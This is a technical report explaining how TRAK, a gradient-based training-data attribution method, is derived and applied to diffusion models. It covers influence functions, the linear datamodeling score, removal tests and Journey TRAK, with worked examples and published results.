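# TRAK for diffusion models: attributing generated images to training data with randomly projected gradients

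## Background: diffusion models, training-data attribution and how attributions are tested

Training-data attribution scores every training example by its contribution to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image generator, the aim is to identify which training images made the model produce a given picture. Much of the interest comes from copyright concerns. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, want attribution so that artists can receive fair credit or payment, and Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, mention the lawsuits against companies that sell generated images. Developers also want to find, and sometimes delete, the data behind an output they dislike.

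A training image is usually said to have contributed to a generated picture to the extent that retraining the model without that image would change the result. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, raise two difficulties in applying this definition to generated images. Some training images may account for a picture's background and others for the object in front of it, so the investigator has to choose which behaviour of the model to explain. It is also less clear than with a classifier how to compare the original model with the retrained one. Contribution can also be understood as resemblance, and people do check attributions by eye. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, warn that this is subjective and unreliable, because two images can look alike even though training on one has little effect on the model's behaviour on the other.

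Sometimes no single training image has much counterfactual effect on a generated picture. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. Networks trained on 100 images or fewer reproduced their training images almost exactly. When each network had 100,000 images, both networks in a pair turned the same starting noise into nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the images in either training set. Since replacing the whole training set barely changed the picture, no single photograph can have mattered much. Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly found that once the training set is large enough, the probability of generating a given picture hardly depends on which half of the data they remove.

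### How a diffusion model learns and generates

A diffusion model is an image generator that works by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that later attribution studies took up. Its training begins by spoiling images. Take an image x, pick a timestep t between 1 and 1,000, and draw an array ε of Gaussian noise, the same size as the image. The noisy image is

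xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. With Ho and colleagues' settings, the image has a weight of about 0.28 at timestep 500, against 0.96 for the noise. At timestep 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, and almost nothing but noise remains.

A neural network with parameters θ receives xₜ and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(xₜ, t). The standard training loss is the squared error of this estimate. For one image it is

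L(x; θ) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t)‖²

with every timestep equally likely. This is the simple loss. A stricter derivation from probability theory would give each timestep its own weight, and Ho and colleagues got better pictures when they dropped the weights. Training adjusts θ to lower the average of L over all N training images. Each step of training uses a random batch of images, with one random timestep and one noise draw for each.

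Even for a single image, the loss is an average over 1,000 timesteps and infinitely many possible noise draws. Researchers therefore estimate the loss and its gradient from a sample of timesteps and draws, and the estimates vary with the sample.

Generation runs in the other direction, starting from pure noise at timestep 1,000. The network estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a scaled copy of that estimate, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise. This gives the slightly cleaner image for timestep 999. Repeating these steps down to timestep 1 produces the final picture. The random seed, the number that initialises the random-number generator, determines both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each step, so the same model with the same seed produces the same picture each time.

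### Leave-one-out retraining

A counterfactual score measures the change in a model output function f(x; θ), a single number computed from the model for the picture x. The natural choice would be the log-probability that the model generates x. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that, for a diffusion model, this number is hard to compute and its gradient is even harder, so they need a proxy. The usual proxy is the simple loss on the picture, on the reasoning that a model that denoises a picture well is also likely to generate it.

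Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) object to this proxy in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* because a change in the loss does not necessarily reflect a change in the generated image. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to measuring a training image's influence with any single score. If a model generates a watercolour of a dog, one training image may have contributed to the dog and another to the watercolour style, yet the two can receive similar scores.

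Once f is chosen, the most direct measurement is leave-one-out retraining. Train on all N images to obtain parameters θ*. Then delete training image zᵢ, train again from scratch to obtain θ₋ᵢ, and compute

Δᵢ = f(x; θ₋ᵢ) − f(x; θ*)

When f is a loss, a helpful training image has a positive Δᵢ, because the model denoises x less well without it and the loss rises. Throughout this report, a positive score likewise means that the training image helped. Papers differ in their sign conventions; Georgiev and colleagues, for instance, subtract in the opposite order.

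Retraining a diffusion model once for each deleted training image takes a great deal of computation. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ho and colleagues needed 10.6 hours to train their model on it, using hardware they compare to eight V100 graphics processors. At that rate, 50,000 runs would take about 60 years on one such machine. Zheng and colleagues trained for about a tenth as many steps, which would cut the total to roughly six years. Both estimates assume one run per deletion, but each deletion would need several, because runs on identical data differ with the random seed, and that variation could easily hide the effect of one image in 50,000. The same retrained models could be used to attribute any number of generated images, but Zheng and colleagues still left the method out of their comparison as intractable.

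Leave-one-out scores can also be misleading when the training set contains duplicates. Deleting one of two copies of an image changes very little, so both copies get a score near zero even if the generated picture depends heavily on them. Methods that retrain on many random subsets and fit scores to the results can do better, because some subsets lack both copies. But Park and colleagues say these methods need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

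### Influence functions

An influence function replaces retraining with calculus. It is a formula estimating how an output changes when one training example is given slightly more weight, or, with the sign reversed, slightly less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive it for deletion. Lower the weight of zᵢ in the training loss by a small amount, and the best parameters move a little. The direction and size of the move follow from the slope of the loss on zᵢ and the curvature of the total loss. Extend the move in a straight line until the weight of zᵢ reaches zero, then multiply by the slope of the output function. The estimate is

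Δᵢ ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(x; θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ; θ*)

The rightmost term, ∇L(zᵢ; θ*), is the per-example gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss on zᵢ with respect to all d parameters. H is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives a parameter change that is large in directions where the loss curves gently and small where it curves sharply. The gradient on the left converts that parameter change into a change in the output.

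Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and is trained on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ, so the best θ is the mean, 6. If the model's output is θ itself, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, so the formula predicts that deleting 12 will change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. The error arises because the formula extrapolates linearly, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. With 50,000 numbers, it would be about 0.002 per cent of the true change.

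Influence functions are even less accurate for neural networks. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025), they assume that the parameters minimise a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and in deep learning they are brittle to changes in the network's settings. A real network's loss is not convex, and training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum.

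The Hessian is also too large to invert, even for the CIFAR-10 model. That model has d = 35.7 million parameters, which take up about 140 megabytes. Its Hessian has d² entries, or about 1.3 quadrillion, and would take up about five petabytes at four bytes per entry. Standard inversion methods need on the order of d³ operations, which is more than 10²². Practical methods replace the inverse with something smaller or more regular, and much of the difference between them is in which replacement they use.

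### The linear datamodeling score

Any such shortcut needs checking against real retraining. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether attribution scores predict how a model's output changes when its training set changes. The tester draws random subsets of the training set, commonly half its size, and trains a new model on each. For a given picture, the tester records each new model's output and predicts it by summing the attribution scores of the images in that model's subset. The LDS for each picture is the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs, and testers average it over many pictures.

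When the output is a loss and positive scores mark helpful images, the prediction for a subset should be minus the sum of its images' scores. Deleting images should raise the loss by the sum of their scores, so a subset that keeps high-scoring images should have a low loss. The published definitions use the plain sum, which, taken literally, would give a good method a negative LDS in this case.

Suppose an attribution method scores four training images, A, B, C and D, at +5, +3, +1 and −2 for some picture. The tester picks four of the six possible pairs, retrains the model on each pair separately, and measures each retrained model's loss on the picture. The numbers are invented. Rank 1 means the lowest loss.

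| Images kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.030 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.041 | 3 |
| B, D | 1 | 3 | 0.036 | 2 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | 0.047 | 4 |

The method ranks two of the four subsets correctly and swaps the other two. The LDS uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6Σδ²/(n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a subset's two ranks and n is the number of subsets. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and opposite orders −1. Papers often report the LDS as a percentage.

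The LDS depends only on how the subsets are ranked. Multiplying all four scores by ten would leave it at 0.8, and so would adding a constant to each score, because every subset contains the same number of images. A method can therefore drop common factors, such as the 1/N in the influence function, without changing its LDS. It can also get a high LDS even if its estimates of the size of every effect are badly wrong.

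Real tests are larger and noisier. Zheng and colleagues used 64 half-size subsets and trained three models with different seeds on each, 192 in all, then averaged the three outputs to reduce the effect of chance. They measured the loss on each picture at all 1,000 timesteps, with three noise draws at each. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each. Training this many models takes a lot of computation, but testers only need to do it once because they can use the same models for every picture and every attribution method.

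When the output is the simple loss, as in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), a high LDS means that the scores predict the order of the retrained models' losses. It is weaker evidence about the images themselves, for the reason that Liu and colleagues give. The size of the training set also affects the LDS. If the set is so large that the output is nearly the same whichever half remains, the order of the retrained outputs depends more on chance, and even accurate scores will match that order less well.

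### The removal test

In the removal test, the tester deletes the training images with the highest scores for a generated picture, retrains the model from scratch, and generates again from the same random seed. The tester then compares the two pictures directly. If the scores are good, the pictures should differ clearly.

Using the same seed makes the comparison meaningful, because a new seed would change the picture whatever the training data. Georgiev and colleagues found that two diffusion models trained on the same dataset tend to generate similar images from the same seed. Liu and colleagues call this "seed consistency" and note that it persists when randomly chosen images are deleted from the training set. A large change after a targeted deletion therefore suggests that the deleted images influenced the original picture. The test also needs a control in which the tester deletes the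 same number of images at random, because any deletion leaves the model with less data and any retraining brings some variation.

These tests differ in how many images they delete and how they measure the effect. Zheng and colleagues deleted the 1,000 highest-scoring images from a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10 and compared 60 pictures before and after. They measured the distance between pixels and the similarity according to CLIP, a network that represents images by their content. Liu and colleagues took the top 2 per cent of training images for each picture in a set, deleted them all together and retrained once. They calculated how well four measures of image similarity separated the targeted deletion from the random one, on a scale where 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means complete separation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran a version that measured how much the loss rose instead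 of comparing pictures.

The removal test is closer than the LDS to what an artist or a court would want to know, and it does not depend on the choice of output function. But it checks only the top of the ranking, so a method could order the remaining images at random and still pass. It also takes more computation per answer, because each pairing of a picture with an attribution method needs its own deletion and retrained model, unless the tester pools pictures as Liu and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues caution that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation, so neither test settles a claim for payment.

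### TRAK in outline

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) starts with a gradient for each training image and one for the generated image. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P, which shortens it from d numbers to k, where k is typically in the thousands or tens of thousands. It then builds a k-by-k matrix from the shortened gradients of all the training images and regularises it by adding a constant λ to the diagonal. TRAK scores each training image by comparing its shortened gradient with the generated image's through the inverse of this matrix.

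## How TRAK is derived: a neural network treated as a regression on its gradients

Park and colleagues built TRAK for classifiers, networks that assign an image to one of several classes. They started from logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In 1981 the statistician Daryl Pregibon published a formula that estimates, without refitting the model, how a logistic regression would change if one training example were removed. The formula does not apply directly to a neural network, so TRAK approximates the network by a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients, and applies the formula to this approximation.

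The derivation has five steps: linearise the network, compress the gradients, estimate the effect of removing each example, average over several models, and shrink small scores to zero.

### Linearising the network

The derivation begins with a choice of model output function. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class of an image z. Park and colleagues use

f(z; θ) = log( p / (1 − p) )

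which is 0 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. Classifiers usually train on the loss −log p, and in terms of f this loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−f))

which is the loss of a logistic regression. The identity holds for any number of classes. A problem with 1,000 classes therefore becomes a single logistic regression on whether the network picks the right class, where comparing every pair of classes would need about a million.

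The loss is a simple function of f, but f is a complicated function of the d parameters. TRAK replaces it with its first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation at the trained parameters θ*:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*)

This approximation is accurate only near the point of expansion. If f were θ² and the trained value were θ = 3, the expansion would be 9 + 6(θ − 3). At θ = 3.1 it gives 9.60, close to the true value of 9.61, but at θ = 4 it gives 15 instead of 16.

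If gᵢ is the gradient of f on training image zᵢ, and bᵢ is the sum of the terms that do not depend on θ, the approximation becomes gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ. This is a logistic regression with weights θ, and its input is the d derivatives in gᵢ instead of the image's pixels. There is no need to compute bᵢ, because it affects Pregibon's formula only through the predicted probabilities, which the network already outputs.

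In this regression, two images are similar if their gradients have a large dot product, so that a parameter change that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. A function that measures similarity between examples in this way is called a kernel. Theorists first studied the gradient kernel in very wide networks before training, where it is known as the neural tangent kernel. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) examined the same kernel after training, and TRAK takes the words "After Kernel" in its full name from that paper. Long found that the kernel changes greatly during training, mostly in the first few passes through the data. On photographs of cats and dogs, a simple classifier using the trained kernel ended up matching the network. Gradients taken after training therefore contain much of what the network has learned.

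Using gradients for all the parameters also matters. Many attribution methods save computation by using only the network's last layer. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK in this way, its LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, the subset of CIFAR-10 that contains only cats and dogs. Both comparisons averaged over 100 models.

### Compressing the gradients

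A regression with d inputs per image is still far too large to work with. TRAK multiplies each gradient by the random matrix P, which has d rows and k columns:

φᵢ = Pᵀgᵢ

Projecting the gradients with the random matrix P approximately preserves their dot products, so the compressed regression behaves much like the original one. The vectors φᵢ form the rows of the N × k projected gradient matrix Φ. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The k × k matrix to invert then has 400 million entries and takes about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

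### Removing one example

Newton's method for minimizing a loss measures the slope and curvature at the current position, fits a bowl that matches both, and moves to the bottom of the bowl. Pregibon's estimate starts from the parameters fitted to all N examples, deletes zᵢ from the loss, and takes a single Newton step towards the new minimum.

At the old minimum, the gradients of the N losses add up to zero. The gradient of the loss on zᵢ is −(1 − pᵢ)φᵢ, so the slope without zᵢ, which is the sum of the remaining gradients, is (1 − pᵢ)φᵢ.

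The curvature of the full loss is the k-by-k matrix ΦᵀRΦ, where R is a diagonal matrix with the entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Deleting zᵢ subtracts pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ from it. Inverting a new matrix for every deleted image would take too long, but the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity in linear algebra, gives each new inverse from the old one. Multiplying the resulting parameter change by the projected gradient φ(x) of the image x whose output is to be explained gives

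f(x; θ*) − f(x; θ₋ᵢ) ≈ φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · φᵢᵀ (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ

Unlike a loss, f is higher when the network does better. The subtraction is therefore in the opposite order from the leave-one-out formula for a loss, so a positive score still means the image is helpful.

The number hᵢ is the leverage of image zᵢ. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the image's gradient points in a direction that few other gradients share. The remaining images then constrain the parameters only weakly along that direction, so removing zᵢ moves the parameters further than the curvature of the full loss would imply. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for this. In the one-parameter model trained on 2, 4, 6 and 12, the influence function predicted that deleting 12 would change the mean by −1.5. Each number contributes a quarter of the curvature, so its leverage is 0.25,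 and the corrected prediction is −1.5/0.75 = −2, which is the true change. The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic, whereas one Newton step on a logistic loss gives only a close approximation.

TRAK then drops two parts of the formula, the matrix R and the denominator 1 − hᵢ. Park and colleagues did this because their experiments showed no benefit from keeping them. The score from a single model becomes

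aᵢ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Dropping the denominator can make the scores too small. The N leverages in the full formula add up to k, so their average is k/N. With 20,000 dimensions and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the average is 0.4, so dropping the denominator lowers the estimate for an image with average leverage by 40 per cent. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, measured this error in ordinary logistic regressions. They deleted between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training examples, refitted the model and compared the real change with the estimates. Estimates without the denominator usually underestimated the change, while estimates with it were close. The difference between the two was large on a dataset of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each. It nearly disappeared under strong regularisation, and also on a dataset with far more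 examples than features.

These results are compatible with Park and colleagues' finding. They judged TRAK by the LDS, which depends only on how the training subsets rank. If most images have similar leverage, omitting the denominator rescales the scores by about the same factor and hardly changes the ranking. A user who wants to know the size of an effect, not just which images matter most, has more reason to restore the denominator.

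### Averaging over several models

Two networks trained on the same images from different random seeds can behave quite differently, and this difference does not come from the training data. TRAK therefore trains M networks, computes the scores from each and averages them.

Each model trains on a different random subset of the images, which contained half of them in Park and colleagues' evaluation. Many of these subsets include only one of two duplicate images, which reveals an effect that leave-one-out retraining misses. Strictly, Pregibon's formula applies only to images that the model trained on, but Park and colleagues found slightly better results when every model contributed to the scores of all N images.

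TRAK averages the weights 1 − pᵢ over the models, averages the rest of the formula separately, and multiplies the two averages. Suppose that for some image two models give weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and values of 1 and 3 for the rest. The average of the two products is (0.1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.8, but the product of the two averages is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the product of the averages differs from the average of the products by the negative of the covariance between the two factors, and that adding more models does not generally remove this difference. It also shows that the difference is too small to blur the distinction between very influential and barely influential examples. Park and colleagues chose separate averaging mainly for numerical stability, but it also gave a better LDS, 0.499 compared with 0.416 for averaging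 the products.

The number of models has a large effect on the LDS. On CIFAR-2, a single model with k = 4,000 gave an LDS of only 0.096. Averaging the models' scores rather than their kernels is also important. When Park and colleagues averaged the kernels and then applied the formula once, the LDS was 0.120. They suggest that a network is better described by many separate regressions than by one regression on an average kernel.

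Training many networks is the most compute-intensive part of TRAK, but several of the networks can be checkpoints from the same run. On CIFAR-10, 100 networks from 100 separate runs gave an LDS of 0.355, while 100 checkpoints from five runs gave 0.329.

### Shrinking small scores to zero

Usually only a few training images have much effect on a prediction, yet the formula gives nearly every image a nonzero score. Most of these scores are small and noisy, and their noise accumulates when thousands of them are added to predict the output for a subset of the training images. Soft-thresholding reduces the noise by moving every score towards zero by a fixed amount s and stopping at zero. With s = 1.5, scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2 become 3.5, 1.5, 0 and −0.5.

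Park and colleagues found this step useful for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but not for tasks with two classes. They suggest that each prediction depends on fewer training images when there are more classes. For CIFAR-10, they chose the number of nonzero scores by testing different values on the models they had already trained. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 scores for each picture because a class has about 1,300 training images.

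### The complete formula and the contribution of each part

Let Qₘ be the diagonal matrix of the weights 1 − pᵢ under model m, and let S be the soft-thresholding operation. The N scores for an image x are

a(x) = S( [average over m of φₘ(x)ᵀ (ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹ Φₘᵀ] · [average over m of Qₘ], s )

The leftmost factor, φₘ(x), describes which parameter changes would alter the output on x. The inverted matrix reduces the weight of gradient directions that are common in the training set and increases that of rare ones. Φₘᵀ compares the result with every training image. Qₘ gives more weight to images that the model has not fitted well. An image with pᵢ = 0.6 gets a weight of 0.4, and one with pᵢ = 0.99 gets 0.01. The formula contains no λ because Park and colleagues relied on the projection alone to keep the matrix invertible. Versions for diffusion models add λ to its diagonal.

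Park and colleagues tested the parts of TRAK on CIFAR-2 by removing or restoring one or two at a time, with k = 2,000 and no soft-thresholding.

| Version of the formula | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK as published | 0.499 |
| Leverage denominator restored | 0.499 |
| R and leverage denominator restored | 0.430 |
| R restored | 0.403 |
| Loss-gradient weights Q removed | 0.391 |
| Inverted matrix removed | 0.056 |

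The inverted matrix makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the score is little more than a dot product between two gradients, and the LDS falls to about a ninth of its full value. TRAK's performance also depends on using gradients of all the parameters and averaging over many models. Even with the matrix, the LDS is only 0.096 with a single model and 0.198 with gradients of the last layer alone.

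Restoring R makes the scores worse, which is surprising because Pregibon's derivation requires R. Park and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that a network that fits its training data well has pᵢ close to 1 for most images, so most entries of R are close to zero. The few remaining images then determine nearly all of ΦᵀRΦ, and its inverse becomes unstable.

The benefit of the weights Q seems to depend on the models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) used TRAK without the weights on image classifiers of many sizes. Some of their networks were so confident that pᵢ was exactly 1, which made both the weight and the score zero, whatever the gradients were. They report that removing Q did not lower the LDS and often raised it, unlike in the earlier test, where the LDS dropped from 0.499 to 0.391. Very confident networks could account for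 the difference.

### Results on classifiers in 2023

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with seven other methods, three of which appear in the table below. TracIn sums dot products of loss gradients from several points during training. The influence function baseline approximates the inverse Hessian by repeated multiplication. Datamodels fit one score per training image to the outputs of thousands of models retrained on random subsets. Each cell lists the LDS, the number of models, and the minutes of computation on one A100 GPU. QNLI is a question-answering task for a language model.

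| Dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5; 3) | 0.056 (100; 100) | – | 0.162 (1,000; 500) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20; 20) | 0.056 (20; 60) | 0.037 (1; 20,000) | 0.199 (5,000; 2,500) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10; 640) | 0.077 (1; 284) | 0.114 (1; 18,000) | 0.344 (20,000; 176,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100; 2,920) | 0.008 (1; 76) | 0.037 (20; over 100,000) | 0.145 (30,000; 525,000) |

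TRAK had the highest LDS in every row and needed between 125 and 275 times less computation than datamodels. Datamodels can score higher with enough retrained models to learn from. TracIn's score on CIFAR-2 matches that of TRAK without its inverted matrix, as expected, since both essentially compare raw gradients. Influence functions were at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues could apply them only to the last layer. With more layers, the inversion either diverged or ran out of memory.

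Even TRAK's evaluation scores are far from 1, partly because retraining introduces randomness that no attribution method can predict. Its attribution scores for individual training examples are less certain than its rankings of whole subsets. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores computed from 100 models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel scores.

A removal test gave clearer evidence. Park and colleagues trained CLIP on captioned photographs, which amounts to two classification problems, picking the right caption for an image and picking the right image for a caption. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5 per cent of the data, and retrained the model. The model's similarity score for the pair fell by 0.36 on average. Deleting the 400 examples with the highest CLIP similarity to the pair lowered the score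 by only 0.11, and deleting the 400 with the highest TracIn scores had no significant effect.

### The connection with the influence function

The same single-model score also follows from the influence function. The Hessian of the loss on one image has two parts:

∇²L = p(1 − p) · ggᵀ − (1 − p) · ∇²f

The first part of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output, and the second from the curvature of the output as a function of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps only the first part. It is exact for a linear model, where ∇²f is zero, and reasonable for images that the network fits well, where 1 − p is small. The approximation also never has negative curvature, which the true Hessian of a neural network can have.

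Summed over the training set, the Gauss–Newton matrix is GᵀRG, where the rows of G are the uncompressed gradients gᵢ. The gradient of the loss on zᵢ is −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ. If we substitute both into the influence function, reverse the sign to match TRAK's convention, compress the gradients and drop R, we get exactly φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The 1/N in the influence function disappears because the Hessian there is an average over the training set, while GᵀRG is a sum.

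One Newton step differs from an influence function with the same curvature matrix only in the leverage denominator, which TRAK leaves out. TRAK's advantage over the influence functions in the benchmark therefore does not come from a different theory of what happens when an example is removed. On QNLI, TRAK restricted to the last layer did about as well as influence functions, with an LDS of about 0.19 for both. Random projection lets TRAK apply the formula to all the parameters, and with all of them, its LDS was 0.589.

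### What the derivation assumes

Pregibon's formula assumes that training has converged, so that the gradients of the training losses add up to zero. Deep networks satisfy this only roughly. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, and Park and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks the parameters and so keeps the loss gradients from summing to zero even at convergence. In practice, TRAK still works fairly well when this assumption is violated. On CIFAR-10, with k = 1,000 and 100 models, the LDS was 0.308 for networks trained for 25 passes through the data, 0.265 for networks stopped after 10, and 0.100 for networks stopped after one.

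A more serious assumption is that the gradients barely change when the training data change. The regression uses fixed inputs gᵢ, computed at θ*, and estimates where the weights would settle without zᵢ. A real network retrained from scratch starts from new random parameters and relearns its features, and Long's experiments show that the gradients change most in this early phase. Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK does not model this phase and name it as a possible source of the remaining error. Tong and colleagues found that linearisation can cause errors as large as the influence itself, while the one-step formula adds very little error.

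The theory is recent even for simpler models. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), earlier error bounds for finite datasets all relied on unrealistically strong convexity assumptions, and significant questions remain about how accurate Newton steps and influence functions are for neural networks.

Finally, the loss must be a convex function of the output f, so that the linearised problem has no false minima. Deep classifiers meet this condition because their loss, log(1 + e^(−f)), is convex in f, even though it is not convex in the network's parameters. Other convex losses also work if their derivative with respect to f replaces the classifier's weights. Park and colleagues advise against using the loss itself as f, although it meets the condition trivially, because the loss is usually a highly nonlinear function of the parameters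 and a linear approximation then fits badly. A diffusion model has no correct class, so it cannot use log(p/(1 − p)) instead.

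## Applying TRAK to a generated image: which quantity to differentiate and how to average it

A diffusion model gives no class probability, so TRAK needs a different model output function for generated images. The natural choice is the simple loss on the generated image, the usual proxy for how likely the model is to generate it. Zheng and colleagues started with this loss, but found by accident that differentiating a quantity that does not measure the model's error gave scores that predicted the loss much better.

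### The direct adaptation

In a classifier, TRAK multiplies each score by 1 − pᵢ, which comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output f. When f is the loss itself, this derivative is 1 for every training image, so the weight matrix Q becomes the identity matrix and drops out. For a single model, with λ added to the diagonal, the score of training image zᵢ for a generated picture x is

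aᵢ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φᵢ

where φ(x) = Pᵀ∇L(x; θ*) and φᵢ = Pᵀ∇L(zᵢ; θ*). The score is positive when the two gradients point the same way, after the matrix has reweighted the directions. A training step that lowers the loss on zᵢ then also lowers the loss on x.

TRAK's derivation does not strictly hold when f is the loss. The Newton step needs curvature, which TRAK gets from the second derivative of the loss with respect to f. That derivative is now zero, so R is zero and the Newton step is undefined. The formula still gives an answer only because TRAK had already dropped R. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is now a sum of products of loss gradients, called the empirical Fisher matrix. It is a common substitute for the Hessian, but it no longer follows from the linearised model.

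The computation runs as follows:

1. Choose a set of evenly spaced timesteps. Zheng and colleagues used 10 or 100; with 10, the timesteps are 1, 101, 201 and so on up to 901.
2. For a training image, draw noise at each chosen timestep, make the noisy image, run the network, and compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to all d parameters.
3. Average these gradients into one vector of d numbers.
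4. Multiply the average by Pᵀ to get k numbers, and store them as that image's row of Φ.
5. When all N rows are ready, compute ΦᵀΦ + λI and invert it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the generated picture, and compute its N scores from the formula.

Projection is linear, so averaging the gradients before projecting them gives the same result as averaging afterwards, and requires only one projection per image. Only step 6 has to run again for a new picture.

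For a CIFAR-10 image, the network outputs an array of 3,072 noise values, and a literal extension of TRAK would need a separate gradient for each. Georgiev and colleagues point out that one gradient per training image is enough, because a training image affects the parameters only through the gradient of its loss.

Most of the computation goes into the gradients. With 100 timesteps, the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 require five million gradients. Zheng and colleagues' training run used ten million, because it passed through the data 200 times. Attribution with all 1,000 timesteps would require 50 million, five times as many as training.

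### Journey TRAK: attributing each step of generation

Zheng and colleagues based this procedure on an earlier method by Georgiev and colleagues, which later papers call Journey TRAK. Journey TRAK attributes the intermediate noisy images instead of the finished image, and produces a separate set of scores for each generation step.

This is done because different features of a picture appear at different steps. Georgiev and colleagues took a generated picture of a horse, went back to various intermediate steps, and completed the generation many times from each. They then used a classifier to measure the proportion of completed pictures that showed horses. It rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, so the training images that account for the horse should have their influence between those steps. The same training image can also help at early steps and hinder at later ones.

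The output function for step t should measure how likely the model is to generate the pictures that could still result from the noisy image xₜ. Computing this directly would mean completing the generation many times and differentiating a likelihood, so Georgiev and colleagues make two substitutions. They replace the possible final pictures with one estimate, obtained by removing all the predicted noise at once:

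x̂ₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

This is roughly the average of the pictures that could still result. They then replace the likelihood with the model's error on this estimate at the same timestep:

fₜ = sum over j of ‖εⱼ − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x̂ₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · εⱼ, t)‖²

where each εⱼ is a fresh noise draw. The training side is the same as in the direct adaptation, with gradients of the simple loss averaged over random timesteps and noise draws. On the generated side, the algorithm computes x̂ₜ, differentiates fₜ with respect to the parameters, projects the gradient and scores the training images, once for every step of interest. It repeats all this for M checkpoints and averages the scores.

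Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 checkpoints and on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with 50. They measured the LDS at every hundredth step, with fₜ as the output, and compared Journey TRAK with CLIP similarity and pixel similarity. Pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially near the start of generation, but only Journey TRAK predicted the retrained models' outputs at every step on both datasets. Journey TRAK also did better in removal tests at step 400.

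As expected, training images with strongly positive scores resembled the generated picture throughout generation. Surprisingly, those with strongly negative scores also resembled it late in generation. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that once the picture is certain to be a horse, no training image can change it into another animal. Training images can then affect only undecided features, such as the horse's colour, and images of other horses affect those most. The researchers could also restrict the scores to part of a picture by ignoring the error outside a chosen patch.

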